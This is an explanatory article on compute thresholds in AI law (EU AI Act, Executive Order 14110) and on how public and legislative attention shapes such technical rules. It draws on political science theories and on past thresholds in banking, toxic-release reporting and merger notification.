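# Public and Legislative Attention to Technical AI Rules Such as Compute Thresholds

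## What compute thresholds are and how attention to them is measured

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation set in a law or government order on artificial intelligence (AI). Developers who use more than that amount to train a model have extra legal duties, most often to report on the model, test it or publish information about it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and American state laws and federal bills have continued to use that figure since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses 10^25, a tenth as much.

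Whether such rules pass, and in what form, depends partly on who notices them. Even readers interested only in the politics need the technical vocabulary, because they can learn little from a poll or vote count unless they know which duty it refers to.

### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes training data. For a language model, the data come as tokens, fragments of text that average a little less than a word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the computer performs during training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

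For language models of the standard design, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations.

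Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the European figure and a little over a third of the American one, so the model would be subject to extra duties under the EU's threshold but not under a 10^26 rule. With three times the data, it would reach 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed both thresholds.

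The formula gives the same total as an example in the EU's official guidance. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the guidance lists 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year at that speed. A real training run would need more chips or more time, because chips in practice run well below their rated speed.

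Deciding which compute to count is harder than doing the multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute behind all 100 counts. Compute for safety tests does not count, and neither does the compute that went into a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation). The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by 30%. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, which stays on the same side of both thresholds.

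Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run, partly because, as of 2024, later rounds of adjustment usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers have since moved more of their computing into those later stages, so whether to count them now matters more.

### What each kind of rule asks of a developer

A compute threshold determines which developers a regulation covers, while their duties are set out elsewhere in the text. On its own, the threshold requires only that a developer estimate its compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare a quantity with a set value, and apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. American banking law uses the same kind of rule to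 single out banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

The European Union uses two thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as "general-purpose". The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this amount of compute as typical for a model with one billion parameters. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes "systemic risk", and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do so for ESM3, a protein research model trained with about 10^24 FLOP.

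A reporting requirement is a duty to give information to a government or the public, and a company can meet it without changing its model. Under Biden's order, a company above the threshold had to notify the federal government of its training plans, describe how it protected the finished model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do harm. The EU also requires notification and reports of serious incidents, but it adds duties beyond reporting, such as reducing the risks a developer finds.

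An evaluation threshold is a test result, or a level of capability, at which further duties or safeguards begin. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, gives an example with CyBench, a set of hacking exercises for AI systems. A law could require protective measures from any developer whose system scores highly on CyBench, or it could require developers to run CyBench and report the score, whatever it is. Only the first law contains an evaluation threshold. The second is a reporting requirement, but a one-line poll question could easily describe both as "mandatory safety testing".

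A single law can use all of them in sequence, as Heim and Koessler recommend. A compute threshold identifies which models need closer scrutiny, developers report and test those models, and the safeguards required for each model depend on its test results.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

The main attraction of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them in detail and know roughly how much compute they will use. Test scores exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. A rule requiring companies to guard a model against theft during training therefore can't depend on either.

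Heim and Koessler add that the figure costs little to calculate and that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. It is also hard to game, since a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model. And it spares small firms. At 2024 rental prices, on what they call an optimistic assumption, the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, more than most start-ups and universities could afford. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any fixed threshold will capture more models every year.

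The weak point of compute thresholds is the link between compute and danger. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Each of these correlations is loose, so the overall link between compute and risk is looser still. Heim and Koessler concede this, calling compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

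The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. It concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker partly relied on cases where small models beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforming Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. She also argued that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, that loose definitions of FLOP left loopholes, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. At the time, no model on the market exceeded the American threshold of 10^26.

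The complaint about justification is hard to answer. Comparing models by parameters alone overstates the small-model evidence, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon had more than 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. A fivefold reduction in compute is still large, but both models were far below both legal thresholds, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about models near 10^26.

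Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They argue that a crude measure is good enough if crossing the threshold only leads to further scrutiny. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the same point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A threshold that triggers a ban needs careful cost-benefit analysis. If a threshold only triggers registration, the worst result of setting it badly is that some company fills in unnecessary forms, a harm they consider practically negligible. This argument is persuasive for harmless models that the rule catches by mistake, but much less so for dangerous models that it misses.

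Such misses became a bigger worry once developers learned to improve a model's answers by using more compute when the model runs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold could match one above it this way, though it expresses doubt that an older model could make good use of, say, 100,000 times the usual compute.

As of late 2025, researchers did not agree on whether laws should use compute thresholds. Bommasani identifies three camps: researchers who find thresholds desirable if governments design them well, researchers who would avoid them, and researchers who would use compute only together with closer measures of risk. The camps differ less than these descriptions suggest. The California report, of which Bommasani was also a lead writer, concluded that compute "should not be used alone" and may serve best as an initial filter, which is nearly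 what Heim and Koessler had recommended a year earlier. Even Hooker, whom Bommasani places in the camp that would avoid thresholds, proposes adjusting the threshold each year to reflect the models on the market, and using an index that combines several measures. Hardly anyone in this literature defends using a fixed threshold alone, and the open question is how much a law should depend on one.

### Opinion, salience and attention

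A headline about "strong public interest in AI rules" could refer to opinion, salience or attention. Opinion is the side a person takes on a question, and salience is how much weight the person gives that question compared with others. Attention is the time and notice people give it. The public gives it attention by reading and searching, journalists by reporting, and legislators through staff work, hearings, bills and votes. Any of the three can change without the others. For example, a committee can work for a year on a bill that no voter would mention, and a scandal can fill the news for a week without changing which issues decide people's votes.

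Pollsters measure opinion with support questions, such as "Would you support or oppose a law requiring companies to test their most powerful AI models before release?" Many respondents will be hearing of the rule for the first time, and people readily judge things they know nothing about. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion. Answers about a real rule described in plain words are more meaningful, because people can respond to the principle. But the answers shift with the wording, and a question that mentions safety but no drawbacks encourages people to say yes. Including an explicit "don't know" option and a fair argument on each side helps.

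The oldest tool for measuring salience is the open question. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and records their answers. The method's main strength is that the question doesn't suggest an answer. Its weaknesses show most with minor issues. An issue can drop because more people name inflation instead, even if they care about the issue as much as before. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may be counted under unemployment. And because 1% of a sample of 1,000 is only ten people, a rise from 1% to 2% between two surveys could be chance.

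Questions that ask people to pick from a list produce bigger numbers, largely because the list suggests answers. In a 1987 experiment, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked one group the open question, and fewer than 3% named any of four uncommon problems. When another group saw those four on a list, with permission to name something else, about 60% picked one of them. A figure for AI from a list of priorities is therefore comparable only with figures from the same list.

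Importance ratings cover one issue at a time ("How important is AI regulation to you personally?"), so a respondent can call a dozen issues very important. The ratings can track change if the wording stays fixed, but they are nearly useless for ranking issues. Exit polls reach people who have voted and require them to choose among issues, but pollsters write the short list beforehand. If AI is not on the list, the results cannot show whether voters cared about it. Some voters also name whatever issue their candidate talked about most, so the answer may follow from the vote instead of explaining it.

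Researchers can measure attention without surveying people by counting news articles and online searches. News counts depend on the search term, because "compute threshold" will find almost nothing, while "AI safety" will find many articles unrelated to thresholds. They also measure what editors published, which may not be what people read. Google Trends reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest moment in the chosen period, so a peak of 100 may represent very few searches or very many. It also doesn't distinguish between searches by students, lobbyists and worried parents.

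Counts of bills exaggerate legislative attention, because introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort and near-identical bills are introduced in several states. Bommasani and colleagues note that state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, but the state measures they describe include rules on subjects other than compute, such as chatbots that must identify themselves and watermarks for AI-generated content. Hearings are a better sign, since committee time is scarce, although they largely reflect what the chair wants to discuss. Recorded votes are the strongest evidence but also the rarest, since most bills never reach one, and a vote on a long bill may have had nothing to do with a threshold in it. Staff do much of the drafting, and their work leaves almost no public record.

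A hypothetical survey shows how much these measures can differ. Before mentioning AI, a pollster asks 1,000 voters an open question about the country's most important problem. Four people mention AI: three fear for jobs, and one wants rules for developers. On that measure, the salience of AI is 0.4%, and that of anything resembling a compute rule is 0.1%. When offered a list of eight issues, 30 people (3%) choose AI. When asked about AI by itself, 600 (60%) call it very or somewhat important. The pollster also asks about a rule that would make developers above 10^26 FLOP publish their safety tests, which 750 (75%) support and 150 oppose, while 100 don't know.

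Suppose also that 3 of the 750 supporters would switch their vote over this rule, as would 6 of the 150 opponents, because those 6 work in the industry. A legislator who backs the rule agrees with five times as many voters as she disagrees with, but she risks losing six votes by supporting it and only three by opposing it.

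## Before 2023: theories of low-attention rules and three earlier thresholds

R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) explains legislators' behavior by their fear of blame. For each issue, Arnold divides voters into attentive publics, who know what Congress is considering and have a view on it, and inattentive publics, who have no firm view. He argues that legislators can't ignore inattentive publics, because an opponent at the next election may tell those voters about the vote. A careful legislator therefore guesses what they would think if they knew, and how likely it is that someone, whom Arnold calls an "instigator," will take the trouble to inform them.

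Voters can punish a legislator for a cost only if they notice it, connect it to a government action, and learn that the legislator contributed to that action. Arnold calls such a cost "traceable". Costs that arrive early and directly, like a new fuel tax, are easy to trace. Leaders who want to pass a painful measure can hide it in an omnibus bill, which combines many unrelated measures in a single vote.

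By this reasoning, companies above a compute threshold notice their costs at once and know which bill to blame. Ordinary voters notice neither a cost to themselves nor the benefit if the rule prevents an accident. A legislator therefore gains almost nothing at the polls by voting for the rule. Voting against it carries a small risk, since an opponent could look up the roll call after an accident. The easiest course is to avoid a recorded vote, so on Arnold's account there should be few of them.

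### Who decides when few people watch

Some issues are also hard for voters to follow even when they try. William Gormley, a political scientist who studied American regulators, sorted regulatory issues in *Regulatory Issue Networks in a Federal System* (1986) by salience and by complexity, meaning how much specialist knowledge a decision requires. Each combination brings in different people:

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
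|---|---|---|
| High salience | "Hearing room": citizens' groups, journalists and politicians take part | "Operating room": politicians take part but rely on experts |
| Low salience | "Street level": lower-ranking officials decide | "Board room": businesses and senior officials decide |

A compute threshold begins in Gormley's "board room" category, which covers complex issues that get little public attention. If the public takes notice, it should move to the "operating room" category, because judging whether 10^26 is the right number would still be difficult. Legislators would then argue over which experts to trust. But an issue's complexity depends partly on how people frame it. It takes expertise to judge whether an operation count is a good proxy for risk, but not to judge whether companies should test dangerous products. Supporters of a rule therefore have reason to talk about testing,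 while opponents have reason to focus on operation counts.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines how businesses use the advantage that low salience gives them. He summarizes his finding in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Many workers can lose their jobs in a takeover, yet voters rarely follow takeover law, and parties and legislatures mostly leave it alone. Managers made the rules because of their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, which Culpepper thinks mattered more than campaign donations.

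*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, illustrates the second half of that line with accounting firms that audited companies while selling them other services. Hardly anyone outside the profession cared about this conflict of interest until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The firms then lost their ability to shape the outcome, and Congress restricted the practice in 2002.

Culpepper's account allows for laws on AI developers. It suggests that, while attention stays low, the rules will be ones the largest developers can accept, because those developers supply the knowledge that legislators lack. Both a cheap reporting requirement and a threshold high enough to exclude most of the industry would fit. This claim is hard to test, because we can learn little about business influence from the passage of a law unless we know what the companies wanted beforehand and what they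 gave up.

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds two qualifications that matter for AI. Legislators will probably keep deferring to business experts on quiet issues unless businesses disagree, and individual companies, above all the technology giants, now often have more influence than the associations that used to represent whole industries. He also accepts evidence from Denmark that unions can win through quiet politics. If quiet politics favors anyone with expertise and access, it might give a small group of AI safety researchers some advantage.

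### The case for staying out of the news

Under the theories above, inattention looks like a problem for anyone who wants strong rules, but a rival school thinks Congress can often pass legislation only when it gets little attention. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2021), in *Shh, Congress IS working*, gave the name "Secret Congress" to legislation that passes with bipartisan votes and little coverage. He and Simon Bazelon developed the argument that summer in the newsletter Slow Boring.

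Bazelon and Yglesias argue that because support for members of Congress now closely follows approval of the president, a famous achievement under a Democratic president hurts Republicans, including those who helped write it. The minority party therefore does better by blocking a prominent bill, even if it likes the contents. A bill that nobody has heard of gives the president no victory, so members can judge it on its merits. Their examples include a rewrite of federal school policy, an anti-money-laundering law and a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics. They advise advocates to brief congressional staff and help interested members with the work rather than run hashtag campaigns.

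The theory has some academic support. The political scientist Frances Lee, whom Slow Boring quotes, found that the parties in the Senate move further apart on an issue when the president champions it. The opposing party may suffer if the president succeeds, whatever the bill contains. A compute threshold could divide the parties in the same way if a president or a famous governor personally championed or attacked it.

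Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* points out that causation may run the other way in the list of quiet successes, because reporters ignore bills that nobody is fighting over. It also cites prominent measures that won support from both parties, including the 2021 infrastructure law and a proposed ban on stock trading by members of Congress, which show that publicity does not always prevent compromise. Lee's work is better evidence for the weaker claim that publicity makes compromise harder, because she compared many votes and accounted for their subject matter.

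Culpepper agrees with Bazelon and Yglesias, who wrote about the "Secret Congress," that a few interested people write low-attention laws. They disagree about who benefits. The 2015 microbead ban shows why it's hard to tell who is right, because it fits both accounts. It passed with support from both parties and almost no public argument, as Bazelon and Yglesias would expect. But the cosmetics industry also supported it, and it displaced state laws, including a stricter one that California had just adopted, as Culpepper would expect. A better test would be a low-attention rule that the largest companies opposed.

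### How attention arrives

Anthony Downs's *Up and down with ecology* (1972) describes how public attention to a neglected problem rises and fades. Experts have usually worried about the problem for years before a dramatic event alarms the public. People first believe that the government can fix it quickly, but their enthusiasm cools as they discover what a solution would cost and who profits from the present arrangement. Interest then declines, often because a newer problem has replaced the old one, which for a long time afterward regains attention only occasionally.

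Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if it harms a minority, if the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful few, and if it has little drama after the events that made it news. AI safety fits these conditions fairly well, at least while most people use AI products without serious harm.

The theory's most useful claims for lawmaking are that agencies and programs governments create during the period of alarm almost always outlast it, and that a problem that has been through the cycle keeps more attention on average than an undiscovered one. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of this and found that government organizations are most active at the peak of public concern or immediately after it. A supporter of AI rules who waits for an accident would therefore need a bill ready, because they would have little time to draft one.

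Downs's theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. It allows the stages to vary in length and interest to revive at irregular intervals, so almost any record of attention fits it. It also gives no way to tell which accident will start the cycle.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways for Congress to learn of problems at agencies. In "police patrols", members and their staff look for problems by reading agency documents, commissioning audits and questioning officials. In "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to inspect an agency's decisions, complain and sue, then waits to hear from them. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time, and legislators who respond to one earn the gratitude of whoever raised it. McCubbins and Schwartz conclude that a Congress that seems to neglect oversight may simply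 prefer fire alarms.

Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, identifies a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the people who raise alarms are affected by the agency's decisions and have interests of their own. An alarm also does not guarantee a response. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that researchers knew far less about why individual legislators choose to intervene than about the procedures that let them. They argue that lobbyists make intervention more likely by doing some of the work for members who already agree with them.

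If AI developers report to an agency in confidence, the public may have no way to raise an alarm. A company that finds the reporting burdensome knows what to complain about and employs people to do it, but a citizen whom a badly tested model might endanger can't know that a report was late or incomplete. Congress would therefore hear mostly about burdens. If developers must publish their reports, journalists, researchers and competitors can also raise alarms, provided that some of them read the reports.

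### What happens to a rule after enactment

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, uses "drift" to describe changes in a policy's effects that occur without much change in the policy itself. His main case is American social insurance. Most programs survived the decades after 1970 with their rules largely intact, but the risks that families faced grew and moved outside what the programs covered, leaving Americans with less protection. When reformers tried in the early 1990s to make up for shrinking private health coverage, business groups and conservatives defeated them. Hacker argues that opponents of a popular policy can often get what they want by blocking updates, which attracts much less notice than a repeal.

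A fixed numerical threshold can drift the other way, covering more firms each year as prices rise, companies grow and computing gets cheaper. Opponents of regulation then need a new law, while supporters don't have to act. The same threshold can also protect less over time if dangerous activity moves below it. Galvin and Hacker add that drift creates new incentives, interests and alliances, and the three histories below support this. Firms that never thought of themselves as the target of a rule find that they are approaching the threshold and that other firms are in the same position.

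Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, asks why some reforms last after the initial excitement fades and others do not. He studied reforms that served the general public against organized interests. Those interests keep paying attention after a reform is signed into law, when the public has stopped. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, summarizes Patashnik's argument that such reforms do best when they change institutions or the way governments make policy. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, for example, it scheduled the abolition of the board that had set fares, and airlines rebuilt their route networks around their new freedom. By the mid-1980s, reversing the reform would have meant creating a new agency and disrupting the whole industry.

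*How long do policy changes matter*, a study mainly of American state referendums, finds that its data best fit an explanation in which people on both sides lose interest after the vote. It finds no sign that policies build their own support. That would mean inattention protects a law, contrary to Patashnik's view that it leaves a law exposed.

Both could be right about different laws. After many referendums, few people have a reason to reopen the argument. But a company that pays for compliance every year always has one, so a compute threshold looks more like Patashnik's cases. If the rule costs very little, though, even the companies may lose interest in reopening it.

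### Bank size: $50 billion to $250 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, became law in July 2010. It required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to banking companies with $50 billion or more in assets. These companies had to meet tighter rules on capital and cash, write plans for their own orderly failure, and undergo stress tests, which estimate losses in a hypothetical recession. Congress did not index the $50 billion threshold, and it gave regulators only limited power to raise it.

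As banks grew, the $50 billion threshold began to cover companies that few people associated with the crisis. Regional banks lobbied to raise it. In 2015 Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, told a Senate committee that midsize banks like his posed no risk to the financial system. His bank then had about $40 billion in assets and expected to cross the threshold. Some of the rule's supporters also favored a higher threshold. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank supervision, suggested one in 2014. Barney Frank, one of the act's two namesakes, said publicly that $50 billion was too low. Later, in June 2015, he joined the board of Signature Bank, which was also growing toward the threshold.

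Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in May 2018. The bill passed the Senate by 67 to 31 and the House by 258 to 159, with Democratic votes in both chambers. The stricter standards stopped applying immediately to banks with less than $100 billion in assets. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion were exempted 18 months later, except where the Federal Reserve chose to keep particular standards, several of which it loosened in 2019. Supporters presented the bill as relief for small community banks, and it did contain other provisions for them. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the bill loudly, and reporters covered the dispute among Democrats, but the threshold never became a common topic among the public.

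The history up to this point fits Culpepper's theory and the Secret Congress theory equally well, because organized business got most of what it wanted and the parties cooperated. But the case for change also had some merit, as Tarullo's support suggests, so deference to lobbyists can't be the whole explanation.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, with about $210 billion in assets. Depositors had withdrawn $42 billion the day before. Signature Bank failed two days later. The failures made the 2018 vote news, and journalists found Becker's statement. Warren and Representative Katie Porter introduced a bill within days to undo the changes. The bank run served as Arnold's instigator because it gave people a reason to look at a roll call that had been public for five years.

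It is less clear than headlines suggested that the old threshold would have saved the bank. In April 2023, Federal Reserve vice chair Michael Barr published the Fed's own review, which blamed both the looser rules and weak supervision. The review estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the old requirement for easily sold assets, which would have been a warning. The stress tests might not have given one, because their scenarios mostly assumed falling interest rates, and rising rates damaged the bank's bonds.

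Congress did not pass the Warren-Porter bill. Republicans controlled the House, and many members of both parties had voted for the 2018 law. In July 2023, regulators proposed tighter capital rules for banks above $100 billion. The banks responded with a public campaign that included television advertising, and in September 2024 Barr announced a much weaker plan that would exempt most banks below $250 billion from the main changes. Downs's account of cooling enthusiasm fits these 18 months well. Culpepper's main claim fits less well, since a prominent bank failure made the threshold famous and business still kept most of what it had won. But the threshold may have become famous without becoming salient, because most voters had little left to be angry about once the government had guaranteed the deposits.

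### Toxic releases: 500 pounds to 5,000 and back

In December 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year, a smaller leak from a West Virginia plant with the same American owner sent more than 100 people to the hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of what factories release into air, water and land. A plant has to report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways.

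The law requires companies to report their releases but does not limit them. It puts pressure on companies by making the reports public. Local newspapers ranked nearby polluters, and environmental groups built databases. Investors also reacted. The economist James Hamilton found that companies with releases to report lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first data came out in 1989.

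A second number determines how much detail a plant must give. If the year's total of a chemical in its waste is below a limit, the plant can file a short form certifying this without giving the amount. In December 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised that limit from 500 pounds to 5,000 for most chemicals, as long as no more than 2,000 pounds entered the environment. The EPA did not change the 25,000-pound threshold, which a casual reader would have checked first.

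People who used the data noticed anyway, and the agency had received more than 100,000 comments on its proposal, most of them hostile. It dropped a companion idea of collecting reports every other year. The House voted 231 to 187 in May 2006 to block the change, but the Senate did not. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in 2007 that more than 3,500 plants could stop filing detailed reports and that about 22,000 of nearly 90,000 such reports could disappear. Twelve states sued. In March 2009 Congress used one section of an omnibus spending act to cancel the change, and the EPA restored the old limit the next month.

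The rule was very dull and the general public never demanded its return, so a theory based only on salience and complexity would have wrongly predicted a win for the regulated companies. McCubbins and Schwartz explain the outcome better. By publishing the reports, the government had created a group of users who would notice any loss of data and knew which members of Congress to call. Patashnik's account also helps, because researchers, reporters and state officials had built their own work on the inventory.

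The users also needed an election. Democrats controlled Congress from January 2007, but President George W. Bush could have vetoed a bill to overturn his own agency's rule, and the reversal became law only after President Obama took office. Congress restored the earlier rule through an omnibus bill, a device that Arnold describes for passing unpopular measures.

### Merger notification: $15 million and an index

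The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. The original threshold was $15 million. Congress left it unchanged for 24 years, during which consumer prices tripled. By 2000 the law covered deals that its drafters would have thought too small. Companies disliked the paperwork, and officials had thousands of filings to read.

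In December 2000 Congress raised the basic threshold to $50 million, slightly more than inflation since 1976 would have justified. It also ordered the FTC to adjust it every year from 2005 in line with growth in gross national product. Notified mergers fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002, though a slump in deals after the dot-com crash caused part of the drop.

This change, too, passed as part of a spending act. *Frankensteins Bills*, a thesis on such packages, argues that voters pay little attention to the detailed contents of laws, so policymakers can use a secondary provision to accommodate organized interests with little electoral risk. The merger provision also had a respectable justification, and it is hard to say how much its inclusion in a spending act mattered.

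The annual adjustment has drawn almost no argument since. Each January the FTC publishes a new threshold, law firms send it to their clients, and it takes effect about a month later. The threshold rose from $53.1 million in 2005 to $126.4 million in 2025. It fell in 2010 and 2021, after the economy shrank, without anyone having to vote for a tighter rule. By contrast, after the FTC expanded the notification form in 2024, the US Chamber of Commerce sued. Businesses were watching the notification duty closely, but there was no decision about the threshold for them to contest.

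An index can still favor one side. If Congress had tied the $50 million to consumer prices instead, the threshold in 2025 would have been about $90 million. Because the economy grows faster than prices, the law has gradually stopped covering some mergers that were large enough to report in 2001, even after adjusting for inflation.

Because few people paid attention to the number, few noticed its effects. The economist Thomas Wollmann, in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), examined the mergers that the 2000 amendment had exempted. Federal investigations of such deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between direct competitors increased. The antitrust laws still applied to these mergers, but officials who received no notice seldom found out in time. Hardly anyone saw the pattern for 19 years, as the theory of fire alarms would predict for a rule whose only audience is a government office.

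This design would be hard to copy for AI because there is no agreed statistic for how much compute makes a model dangerous, whereas most people accept the government's figures for the size of the economy. Hooker proposes adjusting the threshold each year to the models on the market, but someone would have to choose the formula, and developers would have strong reasons to take part in that choice.

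### Predictions for compute thresholds

These theories agree that a compute threshold should at first concern only a few officials, companies and specialists, but they disagree about what those people will do. If Culpepper and Gormley are right, the text should move toward what the largest developers have asked for, with higher thresholds and duties that cost less to comply with, as long as few others are watching. Disagreement among developers should weaken this effect. If a demanding rule passed quietly despite the united opposition of the big companies, that would be evidence against Culpepper and for the Secret Congress view.

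The effect of publicity is a sharper test of these theories. Culpepper would expect publicity to strengthen the rule, or at least to reduce the companies' control over it somewhat. Bazelon and Yglesias would expect support to divide by party and the bill to stall, especially if a president takes a side. The best evidence would come from a single bill before and after it became famous, because comparing little-known bills with famous ones is open to the objection about reversed causation.

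An accident would probably bring a burst of bills and hearings within weeks, and perhaps a new office that outlasts the interest. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a reason to doubt that it would also bring a new threshold. Legislators who had voted against a rule would probably face attacks over that vote, while those who had never had to vote would be safer.

If developers report in confidence, legislators should hear complaints mainly from developers. When reports are public, outsiders should notice any that are missing or lack detail, and should defend the requirement when someone tries to relax it, as users of the toxics inventory did. The comparison with the inventory fails if the reports are published and nobody uses them.

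The way a threshold can be revised will probably determine where the next dispute over it takes place. If only Congress can change it, a growing number of companies will probably find themselves near the threshold and seek relief, as the regional banks did. If an agency can change it, the dispute is likely to move to the agency's proposals and the courts. If it is indexed automatically, there will probably be very little argument after the first year, and mistakes in the index could go unnoticed for a long time.

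## 2023 to early 2025: thresholds adopted in Washington and Brussels with little public notice

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects ranging from visas to copyright, but its reporting rule and the thresholds for it take up less than one page. Less than six weeks later, negotiators in Brussels settled the threshold in the EU's AI Act during an all-night meeting better known for a dispute over facial recognition. President Trump revoked the American rule in January 2025, but the European one is still law, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it since August 2026.

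### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Developers had to report their training plans, their security measures, and who owned and who held the finished model's weights (its parameters).

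Companies also had to report red-team results. Until the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to include the results of any that a company had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. The rule did not require companies to run the tests, so a company that had run none would have had little to report.

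The order told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters the rule covered, and set interim thresholds until it did. The 10^26 threshold, the most widely copied number in American AI law, therefore began as a placeholder. Within a year it looked more permanent, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described it as a standard that had emerged for extra scrutiny, though he expected it to rise over time so that it affected only a few systems.

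When Commerce proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, it left the main number alone and changed the others:

| | Order of October 2023 | Commerce proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 100 gigabits per second, all in one data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

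A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, if its chips ran at their rated speed. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic, it would take about a month. The government wanted to know where such clusters were before a company used one to cross the model threshold.

The biological threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, and low enough to cover university laboratories as well as large companies. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, that much compute would have cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory can afford. The protein model ESM3 used ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. Section 4.2 mattered more to biologists than to most people, but the threshold for large language models became the famous one.

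Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law better known for speeding ventilator and vaccine production during the Covid-19 pandemic. The act lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can meet national defense needs.

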